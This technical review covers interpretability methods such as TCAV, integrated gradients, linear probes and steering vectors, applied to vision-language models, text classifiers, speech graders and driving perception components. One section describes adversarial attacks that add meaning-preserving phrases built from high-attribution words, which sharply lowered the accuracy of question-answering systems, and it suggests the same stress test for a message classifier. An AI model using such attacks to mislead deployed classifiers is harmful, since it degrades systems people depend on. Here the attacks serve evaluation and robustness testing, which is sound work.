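Researchers must also choose whether to compute one activation for the whole image or one for each patch. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored each patch by the dot product of its activation and a concept vector. The scores were noisy. In a picture of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the dog's patches scored high for "animal" but also fairly high for "person". In one collection of photographs, even at the best layers, only about 40 per cent of the patches showing a concept scored higher than 98 per cent of the patches from pictures without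 it.

However, most pictures that contained a concept had at least one such patch. Goldberg and colleagues therefore judged whether a picture contained a concept from its highest-scoring patches alone. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of concepts detected, and is 1 for a perfect detector. With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on everyday photographs, their method scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging over all patches and 0.69 for asking the model in words. The reliable signal was in the top 5 to 10 per cent of scores from patches that showed the concept, and including lower scores made detection worse.

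They explain this by the way transformers pass information between patches. Some attention heads, the parts of a layer that do this, respond to a concept's direction and add more of it. In a simplified model of such a head, the gap between the scores of two patches grows at each layer by the factor

1 + λγV

Here γ measures how strongly the head responds to the direction, λ measures how strongly it adds to it, and V is the attention-weighted variance of the patches' scores. If a few patches already score much higher than the rest, the gaps among the highest scores grow fastest. After many layers, the relative differences would disappear again, but real networks have too few layers to reach that point. Consistent with the theory, switching off these heads reduced the gaps more than switching off random ones.

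A crosswalk may cover only 10 of a frame's 500 patches, so a concept activation vector (CAV) learned from activations averaged over the whole image could mainly reflect the rest of the street. Learning the CAV from labelled patches would avoid this, and an engineer could then compute the model's sensitivity to the concept at the patches that score highest on the CAV.

### Does the model use what it encodes?

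Three studies from 2026 used linear probes and interventions, rather than TCAV or IG, to test whether vision-language models use the visual information in their activations.

In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object is relative to another from the camera's perspective. They trained probes to read the right answer from the model's activations, then asked the questions again with a plain grey image. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

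| Direction | Probe accuracy | Model with the real image | Model with a grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9 | 82.4 | 49.4 |
| Above or below | 94.1 | 58.5 | 59.6 |
| In front or behind | 77.2 | 31.4 | 45.1 |

The model used the image to tell left from right. For front and back, it used the image but tended to answer incorrectly, and it was more accurate without the image. For above and below, the image made no difference, although the probe was most accurate for this direction. Other replacements for the image, including real photographs that didn't match the question, led to the same conclusions. Liao and colleagues report the same pattern across fourteen models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They also report that the reversed answers for front and back emerge as models of the same family get larger.

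Amplifying the "above or below" direction in the model's activations raised accuracy from 59 to 79 per cent. The same change raised accuracy almost as much with the grey image, by 19 points instead of 21. Without that comparison, the intervention would have misleadingly suggested that it had unlocked hidden visual knowledge.

TCAV could mislead in the same way. A high TCAV score would show that the answer depends on the direction, but not that the image determines the activation along it. IG provides a partial safeguard. If the baseline is the grey image and the question stays the same, the image's attributions add up to the change in the answer's log-probability when the real image replaces the grey one. A total near zero means that the image had little net effect, even if individual patches have large attributions that cancel out.

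Liao and colleagues conclude that the probe for above and below had detected the model's tendency to answer "above". That can't be the whole explanation, because "above" was correct for only 31 per cent of these questions and the probe was right 94 per cent of the time. The probe must have used information that varied with the right answer, either from the image or from the names of the objects. The names clearly helped, because the model scored 70 per cent with the grey image when both answers were weighted equally, which is better than chance. Training the probe on activations from grey images would show how much of its accuracy came from the names.

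In *From Perception to Integration*, Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) studied how the use of visual information changes from layer to layer. They gave four models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families simple tasks, such as naming the colour of a marked shape or saying which side has more dots. The models averaged 87 to 91 per cent accuracy without writing out their reasoning. Linear probes could decode the right answers from the average activation of the image tokens at several layers.

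To test whether the model used the information in its image activations, the researchers made pairs of pictures that differed only in the feature that determined the answer. At a chosen layer, they replaced one picture's image activations with the other's and let the model continue. As a control, they used activations from a picture in another pair that had the same answer as the original. In early and middle layers, the swap moved the scores towards the other picture's answer more often than the control did. The effect was less consistent at the last layer they tested, although probes could still decode some of the answers in late layers.

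A likely reason is that the model has already copied what it needs from the image positions to the text positions by then. A CAV from a late layer's image activations could therefore be accurate even though the derivative along it is close to zero, and TCAV would correctly show little influence there. This would not mean that the model ignores the concept, which may have had its effect in an earlier layer. Xu and colleagues measured how often the scores moved but not how far, so even a consistent effect in their test may be too small to change an answer.

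Zhou's (2026) *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* finds that the models it tests rely too little on the right information. It studies false alarms on construction sites, where an excavator can strike a nearby worker. Zhou made 355 pairs of pictures, with the same worker close to an excavator in one and well clear of it in the other, and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B whether each scene was hazardous.

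Both models encoded the distance. Probes ranked a near scene above a far one with a probability of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL. The models also used it, giving the near scene a higher hazard score in 79 and 73 per cent of the pairs. Yet they called 74 and 100 per cent of the *far* scenes hazardous. Zhou describes the hazard score as

S = b + Δr + ε

Here *r* is 1 for a near worker and 0 for a far one, Δ is the effect of moving the worker closer, *b* is the average score of far scenes, and ε is the remaining variation. The model outputs "hazard" if S is above zero. For example, if *b* is 2 and Δ is 0.8, far scenes score 2 on average and near scenes 2.8, so the model outputs "hazard" in both cases.

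Most of the bias toward calling scenes hazardous seems to come from seeing a worker and an excavator together. Without the worker, Qwen called only 11 per cent of the scenes hazardous. The worker's presence affected the score 2.4 times as much as distance did in Qwen and 3.2 times as much in InternVL. Changing attention heads, single neurons or directions in the activations didn't remove the bias. Basing the decision on the model's own encoding of distance helped more, raising the share of safe scenes that Qwen judged correctly from 36 to 58 per cent with the same share of real hazards detected.

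TCAV could easily miss this fault because its score doesn't measure the size of an effect. If moving the activations towards "near" raises the hazard score in most pictures, "near" gets a high TCAV score, so the system could seem safe even if distance matters too little to change the answer. IG could help if the baseline were the same scene without the worker, because the attributions would then add up to the worker's effect on the hazard score. Comparing that total for near and far versions of the scene would show how much of the effect depends on distance.

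## What do the methods reveal about language models?

Suppose a car maker uses a language model as a perception component. The model labels each customer message "urgent" or "routine", and a dispatch program sends a mechanic to the urgent ones. To find out why the model labeled "the brakes failed on the motorway" urgent, an engineer can explain the logit of that label, or the log-probability of the word "urgent" if the model generates its answer as text.

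### Integrated gradients on words

For text, IG gives every number in every word's embedding an attribution, and adding these up gives one attribution per word:

attribution of word t = Σ_j (e_tj − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂e_tj dα

Here e_tj is the *j*-th number in the word's embedding and b_j is the corresponding number in the baseline. All the words move from the baseline to their real embeddings at the same time. If the embedding of "brakes" had two numbers, with attributions of 0.5 and −0.2, the word's attribution would be their sum, 0.3.

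The baseline has to represent a missing word. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros, although no text could produce it. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a word with no importance would have an embedding of length zero. This argument is weaker for current language models, which usually rescale each token's vector before a layer uses it.

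Other researchers use as the baseline a padding token, which normally fills up short inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that models trained to predict the next token never learn to treat zeros or padding as an absence of information. Its own model is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text, so the embedding of its mask token represents a missing word. Training includes only the two ends of the path from the mask to the word, never a blend of them, although the paper claims that the model was trained on every state along the path.

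### Points that match no word

When Integrated Gradients is applied to text, the point halfway between a baseline and the embedding of a word such as "failed" usually matches no word, whereas a half-faded photograph still looks like a photograph. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that gradients at such points may be poor evidence of how the model processes real text. Their method, DIG, replaces the straight path with one that passes close to real words.

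DIG works back from the word towards the baseline. At each step, it selects a suitable neighbouring word and adjusts that word's embedding so that every number lies between its value at the current word and its value at the baseline. Suppose the word is at (4, 4), the baseline is at (0, 0), and a neighbouring word is at (2, 4.2). The 4.2 is out of range, so with ten steps DIG replaces it with 4 − 4/10 = 3.6. The path then passes through (2, 3.6), which is 0.6 away from a real word, while the straight line to the baseline comes no closer to that word than about 1.6.

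Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on three small language models that classify reviews as positive or negative. They removed the 20 per cent of words with the highest attributions and measured the drop in the probability of the predicted class, so a larger number is better. The table compares IG with the version of DIG that did best on average:

| Reviews | DistilBERT, IG | DistilBERT, DIG | RoBERTa, IG | RoBERTa, DIG | BERT, IG | BERT, DIG |
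|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.248 | 0.310 | 0.222 | 0.218 | 0.237 | 0.292 |
| IMDB | 0.182 | 0.319 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.107 | 0.221 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.208 | 0.257 | 0.149 | 0.148 | 0.203 | 0.267 |

Sanyal and Ren report that DIG beat the older methods on all their measures in eight of the nine settings. Their figures don't quite support this, since neither version of DIG beat IG on this measure for RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes.

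The figures also cast doubt on the explanation for DIG's success. For RoBERTa, DIG brought the points about 31 per cent closer to real words on all three datasets, but the result in the table got slightly worse each time. For DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes, it brought them only 5 per cent closer, but the result clearly improved. Something other than the distance to real words must matter too. One possible factor is that all the words move at once, so even if every point matched a real word exactly, the text halfway along the path would be a string of loosely related words that nobody would write.

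*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) instead places evenly spaced points on the straight line and looks for words near each one, which keeps the steps more regular.

### Question words that systems ignored

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced IG, applied it to a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they require. IG mostly attributed the predictions to sensible phrases, such as "how many" for a number. But it also attributed a yes-or-no prediction partly to the name "charles", presumably because of a coincidence in the training questions. Replacing "charles" with another name would test whether the prediction depends on that name.

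In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) turned this kind of observation into a systematic test of three question-answering systems, one each for images, tables and passages of text. Their baseline kept the image, table or passage but left the question empty, so the attributions measured only the effect of the question's words.

The image system correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on either side of a building were. Most of the words in the question, including "symmetrical", had attributions near zero. The researchers then asked how *spherical* the bricks were, and the system again answered "very". When they replaced the subjects of questions with unrelated nouns that tended to get low attributions, such as "tweet" or "childhood", 75.6 per cent of the previously correct answers stayed the same.

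They also deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, and the system kept more than half of its original accuracy of 61.1 per cent. Much of the remaining accuracy did not depend on the word "color", because the system kept 44.3 per cent of its original accuracy even when the questions were empty. It could often guess the answer from the image.

For the strongest attacks, Mudrakarta and colleagues added phrases that don't change a question's meaning. They built some phrases, such as "in not many words", from words that often had high attributions, and others, such as "answer this for me", from words with low attributions. The last two columns of the table below appear to count a question as correct only if the system answered it correctly with every phrase in the set.

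| System | Original accuracy (%) | With high-attribution phrases | With low-attribution phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 61.1 | 19.0 | 46.9 |
| Questions about tables | 33.5 | 3.3 | 27.1 |

The comparison with low-attribution phrases makes this good evidence for IG, since any odd phrase might confuse a system. Length doesn't explain the difference. "In not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words, but the first lowered the image system's accuracy to 32.5 per cent and the second only to 49.8. For the table system, the researchers used four high-attribution phrases and only two low-attribution ones, which favours the attack, but two of the four were enough to reduce accuracy to 5.6 per cent.

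The table system turns each question into a short program and runs it on the table. When the question was which nation earned the most gold medals, the system selected an operation that picks the first row, and IG traced this selection to the word "gold". The answer was correct only because the table listed the nations in order of gold medals. The system's accuracy fell from 33.5 to 23 per cent on tables altered to expose such shortcuts.

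For the system that reads passages, attributions helped predict which attacks would work. Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 attacks in which earlier researchers had added misleading sentences to passages. The attacks failed 63 per cent of the time when the added sentence lacked a high-attribution noun or adjective from the question, and 40 per cent of the time otherwise.

These systems are far weaker than current language models, so their particular faults are only of historical interest, but the procedure is still useful. An engineer testing the message classifier could collect the words most often credited for the label "urgent", add them to routine messages in harmless phrases, and count how many labels change.

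### Integrated gradients on large models

Recent papers disagree about how well IG works on large language models. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to find influential tokens for steering a model, found IG more reliable than plain gradients and SmoothGrad for both language models and vision-language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that IG performs poorly on large language models because its path leaves the data they were trained on, and that IG needs about 20 times as much computation as the paper's own method.

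Part of the disagreement may come from how the papers use IG. *Jacobian Scopes* uses an all-zero baseline and scores each token by the norm of its attribution vector instead of the sum of its attributions. Like taking absolute values, this can exaggerate the influence of a token whose contributions cancel, and the scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

Goldberg and colleagues used nine attribution methods, including IG, to find where a concept appears in student essays. They applied each method to a score for how closely the activations of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision matched the concept. When they used one concept vector for the whole dataset, IG's highlights were as plausible as those of the best other methods, with an F1 score of 0.40 for agreement with passages people had marked. When they instead built the target from each essay's own highest-scoring tokens, IG ranked eighth of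 nine in both the insertion and deletion tests, which measure how faithful the highlights are to the model.

If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, an attribution method can credit the answer to that reasoning rather than to the prompt, much as it can credit earlier words in vision-language models. *DeltaTrace* (2026) allows the target to be the log-probability of all or any part of the response. The method replaces prompt tokens with the embedding of the end-of-sequence token and divides the resulting change in the target among the prompt tokens. Using the whole response as the target can also credit words that influenced the reasoning, including those that only affected its phrasing, so it makes sense to explain the answer alone as well.

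*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) computes IG at each step as the model fills in the text, using a masked prompt as the baseline. It describes the result as an exact division of the prompt's causal effect, but only the total is causal in that sense. Each token's share still depends on the integration path, as it does for images.

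### Scoring the parts inside a language model

Researchers also use IG to find a circuit, the set of internal parts responsible for a behaviour. Conductance, described earlier, is one way to score a part. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which compares attribution methods on the MIB benchmark, calls conductance arguably the most principled way to apply IG to internal parts. But it notes that recent benchmarks of gradient methods omit conductance and use slightly different formulas. One of these formulas averages the gradient along the path, then multiplies that average by the part's total change in activation.

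The earlier example, in which two units have the activations x and x² and the output is their product, shows why this matters.

| Method | Unit with activation x | Unit with activation x² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Straight line between activations | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average gradient times total change | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |

The last method leaves a sixth of the output unattributed because the x² unit changes most towards the end of the path, where its gradient is also largest. It would also assign zero attribution to a unit that rises and then returns to its starting value, however much that unit affected the output in between. A poor benchmark result for "IG" may therefore reflect only one of these formulas.

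### Concept vectors in speech graders

Some language tests use a model to grade spoken English, and the grade can affect an immigration or job application. In *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) tested whether two such graders are sensitive to a speaker's first language, gender or age. One grader, based on BERT, receives only a transcript, while the other, based on Whisper, also receives the audio. Human examiners had graded the 1,657 training speakers in the main dataset on a scale from 0 to 6.

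Each CAV separates speakers with an attribute from those without it. Labroo and colleagues measure the angle between the CAV and the gradient of the score, instead of counting positive derivatives as TCAV does, because the graders output a score and not a class. The table shows the average cosine of that angle, which is positive if moving along the CAV raises the score and zero if it has no effect. The paper reports 1 minus this number. The accuracies give equal weight to speakers with and without the attribute, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The BERT columns are for its last hidden layer, and the Whisper columns are for the input to its final scoring layers.

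| Concept | Difference in human score | BERT accuracy (%) | BERT cosine | Whisper accuracy (%) | Whisper cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proficiency of A2 or higher | 2.51 | 87.4 | 0.54 | 91.8 | 0.17 |
| First language Dutch | 0.82 | 65.6 | 0.48 | 88.5 | 0.04 |
| First language Gujarati | −0.45 | 66.4 | −0.10 | 88.9 | 0.00 |
| Female | 0.00 | 51.8 | −0.11 | 85.0 | −0.02 |
| Aged 30 or under | −0.17 | 54.3 | −0.06 | 75.3 | −0.01 |

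Labroo and colleagues conclude that the Whisper grader encodes much more information about the speaker than the BERT grader does but hardly uses it, while the BERT grader reflects the score differences between language groups. Audio plausibly reveals gender and accent better than a transcript does, but there are two reasons to be cautious about the comparison.

Labroo and colleagues measured the accuracies on the training set, and the Whisper layer produces 2,048 numbers for each of the 1,657 speakers. With more numbers per speaker than speakers, a linear classifier can usually separate any two groups, even random ones. They limited this by penalising large weights, but only a test on new speakers, or on randomly assigned labels, would show how much of the accuracy comes from overfitting.

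The cosines aren't directly comparable either, because two random directions tend to be much closer to a right angle in a large space than in a small one. In *d* dimensions, their cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.02 for the Whisper layer and 0.22 for the 20-dimensional BERT layer. Roughly, then, the Dutch result is about 2.1 standard deviations from zero for BERT and 1.8 for Whisper, which is hardly a difference. The slight effect against women in the BERT grader is only half a standard deviation from zero. The cosine also doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so it can't show how many points a speaker gains or loses.

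Even a large effect for Dutch wouldn't prove bias, because Dutch speakers also scored higher with human examiners, so the CAV for "Dutch" probably points partly towards good English. The engineer could reduce this problem by comparing Dutch speakers with others who have the same human score, and then report how much the predicted score changes between the two groups' average activations.

Labroo and colleagues also tried learning the CAVs with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a longer list in which most entries are zero. The concepts became easier to detect, but their measured influence mostly shrank. For Dutch in the last BERT layer, the cosine fell from 0.48 to 0.08.

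### Detecting a concept and steering with it

Concept vectors can be good detectors in large models. Goldberg and colleagues compared them with asking Llama-3.2-11B-Vision whether a text contained a concept. Judging each text by its highest-scoring tokens gave F1 scores of 0.64, 0.70 and 0.45 on three collections of text, while asking the model gave 0.29, 0.51 and 0.25. Averaging over all tokens gave 0.51, 0.52 and 0.28, so much of the advantage came from using only the highest-scoring tokens. A stronger model might answer the question better.

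Steering means adding a concept vector to the activations to make the model express the concept. A vector that detects a concept well may steer badly. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, cite several studies that found this, including one by Wu and colleagues (2025), who introduced the AxBench benchmark. To explain it, they calculate how fast the total probability of the concept's words changes as the activation moves along the vector:

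rate = σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

Here *v* is the concept vector, and Jv lists how fast each word's logit changes along *v*. The list *r* has a 1 for each of the concept's words and a 0 for every other word. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment.

Suppose the message classifier is about to write "routine", "unsure" or "urgent", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and "urgent" is the concept's only word. Four different vectors might have these effects:

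| Change in the logits of "routine", "unsure" and "urgent" | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Rate for "urgent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 0.87 | 0.40 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.40 | undefined | 0 |

All four raise the logit of "urgent" equally, so TCAV would count each as positive. But only two make the word more likely, and one makes it less likely. As with the retinopathy grades, the engineer should use the difference between two labels' logits, or the label's log-probability.

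Responsiveness is low if the concept's words are already very likely or very unlikely. At a probability of 0.999, it is only about 0.03.

Shafran and Geva tested the formula on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Steering had 84 per cent less effect when capacity was low, and 95 per cent less when responsiveness was low, than when all three factors were high. When alignment was low, the vector could make the concept's words less likely.

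They also compared two ways of finding the vector. The difference of means had 26 per cent more capacity than the direction of a linear classifier, which fits the earlier advice to use the difference of means for TCAV and the classifier for detection. When they restricted the classifier to directions that strongly affect the output, steering improved by 17 to 118 per cent across models, while the classifier's median accuracy as a detector fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. The restricted classifiers often steered about as well as the difference of means, which is simpler to compute.

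The best direction for a concept also varied with the text. For most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, and a direction taken from one text kept at most 40 per cent of its alignment when used in another. The effect of adding a concept vector also depends on its position in the text. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", adding the vector for "green" at the word "green" had 3.2 times as much effect on the next word as adding it at the end. Computing TCAV only at the last token could therefore miss most of a concept's influence.

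These experiments measured whether a vector makes the model *write* about a concept. The engineer with the message classifier might instead want to know whether an angry tone makes the label "urgent" more likely. The engineer can test this with the same formula if *v* is the vector for an angry tone and *r* marks the word "urgent". A vector could do well in one test and badly in the other, so published steering scores are a poor guide to whether a classifier relies on a concept.

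## What changes in the mathematics when perception is studied alone?

TCAV and IG need only a function that turns an input into a number, and the gradients of that function. An engineer can therefore run them on a perception component without knowing what the planner does with the component's output. Let g be the component, which turns the input x into the output p = g(x), and let h be the rest of the system, which turns p into an action, such as a braking force, so that the whole system is h(g(x)). In the TCAV formula, h stands for the network's later layers, but here those layers are part of g.

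The results for g are the same whatever h is, but what they imply about the action depends on h. Lundstrom and colleagues split a network in the same way to study its hidden layers, so their IG formula also applies to a system, with the interface in place of the hidden layer. The worked examples and the TCAV conditions below follow from the definitions and don't come from published work.

### How the wider system reweights the credit

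By the chain rule, the gradient of the system is the gradient of the component multiplied by the slope of h. Putting this into the IG formula gives the system's attributions:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ h′(p) × ∂g/∂x_i dα

The system's integral differs from the component's only by the factor h′(p), which measures how strongly the action responds to p at each point on the line from the baseline to the input. If the interface has several outputs, each output's gradient is multiplied by its own such factor, and the system's integral contains the sum of these products.

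If h is a weighted sum, its slopes are constant, so the system's attributions are exactly the same weighted sum of the component's attributions. Suppose the braking force is 3p₁ + 2p₂, and a pixel has an attribution of 0.1 for p₁ and 0.2 for p₂. Its attribution for the braking force is then 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7. This is the linearity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, applied to a system instead of a network.

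If h is not linear, the attributions can differ. For example, let the component's output be p = g(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 1) + max(x₂ − 1, 0), and let the braking force be h(p) = p². Both inputs rise together along the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (2, 2), but only x₁ affects p in the first half and only x₂ in the second.

| | Moves p | Attribution for p | Attribution for p² |
|---|---|---|---|
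| x₁ | from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | from 1 to 2 | 1 | 3 |

The two inputs receive equal attributions for the component's output, but for the system's output x₂ receives three times as much as x₁. This is because p² rises faster when p is already high, which is when x₂ acts.

An engineer who knows the slope of h can bound this effect. If the slope stays between 0.9 and 1.1 along the line, and a pixel never switches between raising and lowering p, the pixel's system attribution is within 10 per cent of its component attribution. If the pixel does switch, the two attributions can even have opposite signs. Suppose a pixel contributes 0.3 to p in the first half of the line and −0.2 in the second, so its component attribution is 0.1. If the slope of h is 1 in the first half and 2 in the second, the pixel's system attribution is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1.

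Studying the planner alone has a similar problem. Let the two parts of g be separate outputs, p₁ = min(x₁, 1) and p₂ = max(x₂ − 1, 0), and let the braking force be p₁ × p₂. IG on the planner, along a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), gives each output a credit of ½. In the whole system, p₁ rises first, while p₂ is still 0 and the force can't change, so p₂ gets all the credit. This credit is the conductance that Dhamdhere and colleagues defined for hidden units, and it depends on the order in which the component's outputs change.

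### Can an engineer reconstruct the system's attributions?

The parts of a system may belong to different companies that won't share their models. For this case, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, propose that each company explain its own model and pass the credit back to the one before it. With a single output, their rule is

system attribution of x_i = attribution of p in h × (attribution of x_i in g) / (g(x) − g(x′))

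In the example with p², the whole change of 4 is attributed to p, and g changes by 2, so each input gets 4 × 1/2 = 2. The total is right, but IG gives 1 and 3 for the system. The rule approximates Shapley values, which for this system are also 2 and 2, so the difference from IG isn't an error by the rule's own standard.

No rule that uses only the component's attributions could recover the 1 and 3. If the inputs swapped roles, so that g = max(x₁ − 1, 0) + min(x₂, 1), the component's attributions would still be 1 and 1, but the system's would be 3 and 1. The integral loses the information about which input affected p when p was high. To keep it, the component's owner would have to report the gradients at every step along the line, so that the planner's owner could multiply them by the slopes of h. Chen and colleagues consider their rule better suited to debugging than to high-stakes decisions,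 because it doesn't guarantee axioms such as implementation invariance.

### The hard threshold

Many planners contain a rule such as "brake if p is above 0.5". This rule outputs 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Applying IG to the whole system therefore gives every pixel an attribution of zero, even if the frame makes the car brake and the baseline doesn't. Completeness fails because its proof requires a continuous function. A completeness check would reveal the problem, since the attributions add up to 0 while the output changes by 1.

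IG on the component still works, because p rises smoothly. But it has no information about the threshold. Suppose that the baseline scores 0 and that two similar frames have these attributions:

| | Pedestrian | Crosswalk | p | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame A | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | brake |
| Frame B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 | drive on |

Nobody could tell from the two maps that the car brakes in one case and not in the other. A better attribution method would not produce clearly different maps either, because p hardly differs. If the component's gradient changes gradually, the result of Lundstrom and colleagues mentioned earlier limits how much the maps can differ. For example, suppose pixels range from 0 to 1, no entry of the gradient exceeds 2, and the gradient changes by at most 4 per unit of distance. Moving the frame by a distance of 0.01 then changes any attribution by at most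 0.04. The action has no such limit, so an engineer should report how far p is from the threshold along with the map.

One possible repair is to replace the threshold with a steep but smooth curve. Nearly all the credit then comes from the point where p crosses the threshold. For the component g above and the input (2, 2), a threshold of 0.5 gives x₁ a credit of 1 and x₂ a credit of 0, while a threshold of 1.5 swaps these values. The attributions for g itself are 1 and 1 at either threshold.

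The repaired attributions can mislead too. With the threshold at 0.5, only x₁ gets credit, even though either input alone would make the car brake. With the threshold at 1.5, only x₂ gets credit, even though the car brakes only if both are present. A steeper curve also requires more steps in the calculation, because equally spaced points can miss a narrow rise entirely.

*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) deals with jumps directly. Merrill and colleagues worked at a lending company, where models often consist of decision trees, whose output changes only in jumps. Their method applies ordinary IG to the smooth stretches between jumps, then adds the credit for each jump. If a jump occurs when a single feature passes a fixed value, that feature gets all the credit. In a model that takes camera images, however, the boundary between braking and driving on depends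 on thousands of pixels at once. Merrill and colleagues suggest dividing the credit according to the direction perpendicular to such a boundary, but their proof doesn't cover this case. They also point out that different ways of smoothing a jump can give different attributions.

### When TCAV scores carry over

For TCAV, the chain rule applies at a single point instead of along a line. If S is the conceptual sensitivity of p for one picture, the conceptual sensitivity of the action is

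S(action) = h′(p) × S

Kim and colleagues count only whether each sensitivity is positive. If h has a positive slope at every picture's p, every sign stays the same, and so does the TCAV score. The t-test result also stays the same, since the score for each random set is unchanged. This makes TCAV more robust to isolation than IG. In the example with p², the attributions changed, but the TCAV scores would not, as long as p is above zero for every picture.

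The slope has to be positive, however, and in a real planner it may not be. Suppose that 75 of 100 pedestrian pictures have a positive sensitivity to "crosswalk" and the other 25 have a negative one, so the component's score is 0.75. The score for the action then depends on the planner:

| Planner | Slope of h | TCAV score for the action |
|---|---|---|
| Braking force rises with p | positive | 0.75 |
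| Target speed falls as p rises | negative | 0.25 |
| Braking force is at its maximum above p = 0.9, where 60 of the 75 pictures lie | zero for those 60 | 0.15 |
| Car brakes if p is above 0.5 | zero | 0 |

The score of 0.25 isn't misleading if the engineer remembers that a lower target speed means more caution. In the last two rows, the score drops because zero sensitivities don't count as positive, not because crosswalks make the car less likely to brake.

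With several outputs, the sensitivity of the action is the sum of the outputs' sensitivities, each multiplied by the slope of h with respect to that output. Suppose p₁ is the score for "pedestrian", p₂ is the score for "poster of a pedestrian", and the planner sets the braking force to p₁ − p₂. If the sensitivities to a concept are 0.3 for p₁ and 0.5 for p₂, the sensitivity of the action is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the concept raises both outputs but lowers the braking force. If the signs were the same for every picture, the concept's TCAV score would be 1 for both outputs and 0 for the action.

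If the two sensitivities were 0.5 and 0.3 instead, each output would still score 1, but the action would score 1 too. An engineer can't tell the two cases apart from the component's scores alone, and should therefore store the sensitivities themselves for each picture and combine them once the planner is known.

If the action rises with both outputs, a concept's scores for those outputs are enough to give a rough lower bound on its score for the action. For example, if a concept scores 0.9 for one output and 0.8 for the other, at least 70 per cent of the pictures have positive sensitivities for both, so its score for the action is at least 0.7.

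### Logits, probabilities and labels

The same issue arises inside the component if the engineer explains the logits but the planner receives probabilities. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, then acts as part of h. According to Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, the probability of a class changes at the rate

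rate of probability = probability × (rate of the class's logit − average rate of all logits)

The average weights each logit by the probability of its class. This is why a class can become less probable even though its logit rises, as in the earlier examples.

Lerma and Lucas recommend applying IG to probabilities rather than logits. They show that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if the amount varies with the input. Two networks could therefore give identical probabilities near an input and still have very different logit attributions. However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods that integrate gradients performed better on logits, partly because their maps located the relevant region more accurately.

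A sharper attribution map of the logit helps find suspicious regions, but the planner never receives the logit. To explain the planner's action, an engineer should explain the output that the planner does receive. If that output is only a label, the closest smooth quantity is the difference between the two highest logits, because the label switches when that difference reaches zero.

### What isolation gains and loses

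Studying perception alone gives the engineer a defined output and usable gradients, which a planner full of rules and thresholds may not provide. The results for the perception model also remain valid if another company replaces the planner. However, the engineer loses the connection to the action, which depends on the slopes and thresholds of the planner h. Two further losses occur because many systems are more complex than h(g(x)).

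Explaining one perception component leaves out information that reaches the decision by another route. Suppose a separate crosswalk detector uses the same camera frame and produces a score c, and the braking force is p + 0.5c, where p is the pedestrian component's output. If the crosswalk's pixels have an attribution of 0.1 for p and 0.8 for c, their attribution for the braking force is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. An explanation of the pedestrian component alone would show only a fifth of their influence. Chen and colleagues studied a simulated lending system with a similar structure, in which the bank's model received a fraud score, a credit score and additional data of its own. Explaining either score would have left out the bank's additional data, while explaining only the bank's model would not have shown what the scores were based on.

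The second difference is feedback, since the car's action changes the next frame. Let the score p equal the pedestrian's apparent size in the frame, and let the braking force equal p. Without braking, the pedestrian would appear 1.2 times as large in the next frame, and braking reduces that size by half the braking force. If p is larger by 0.1 in the first frame, then p in the second frame rises by 0.12 without braking but only by 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07 with it. IG and TCAV give the same results for the perception component in both cases, because they treat each frame as given.

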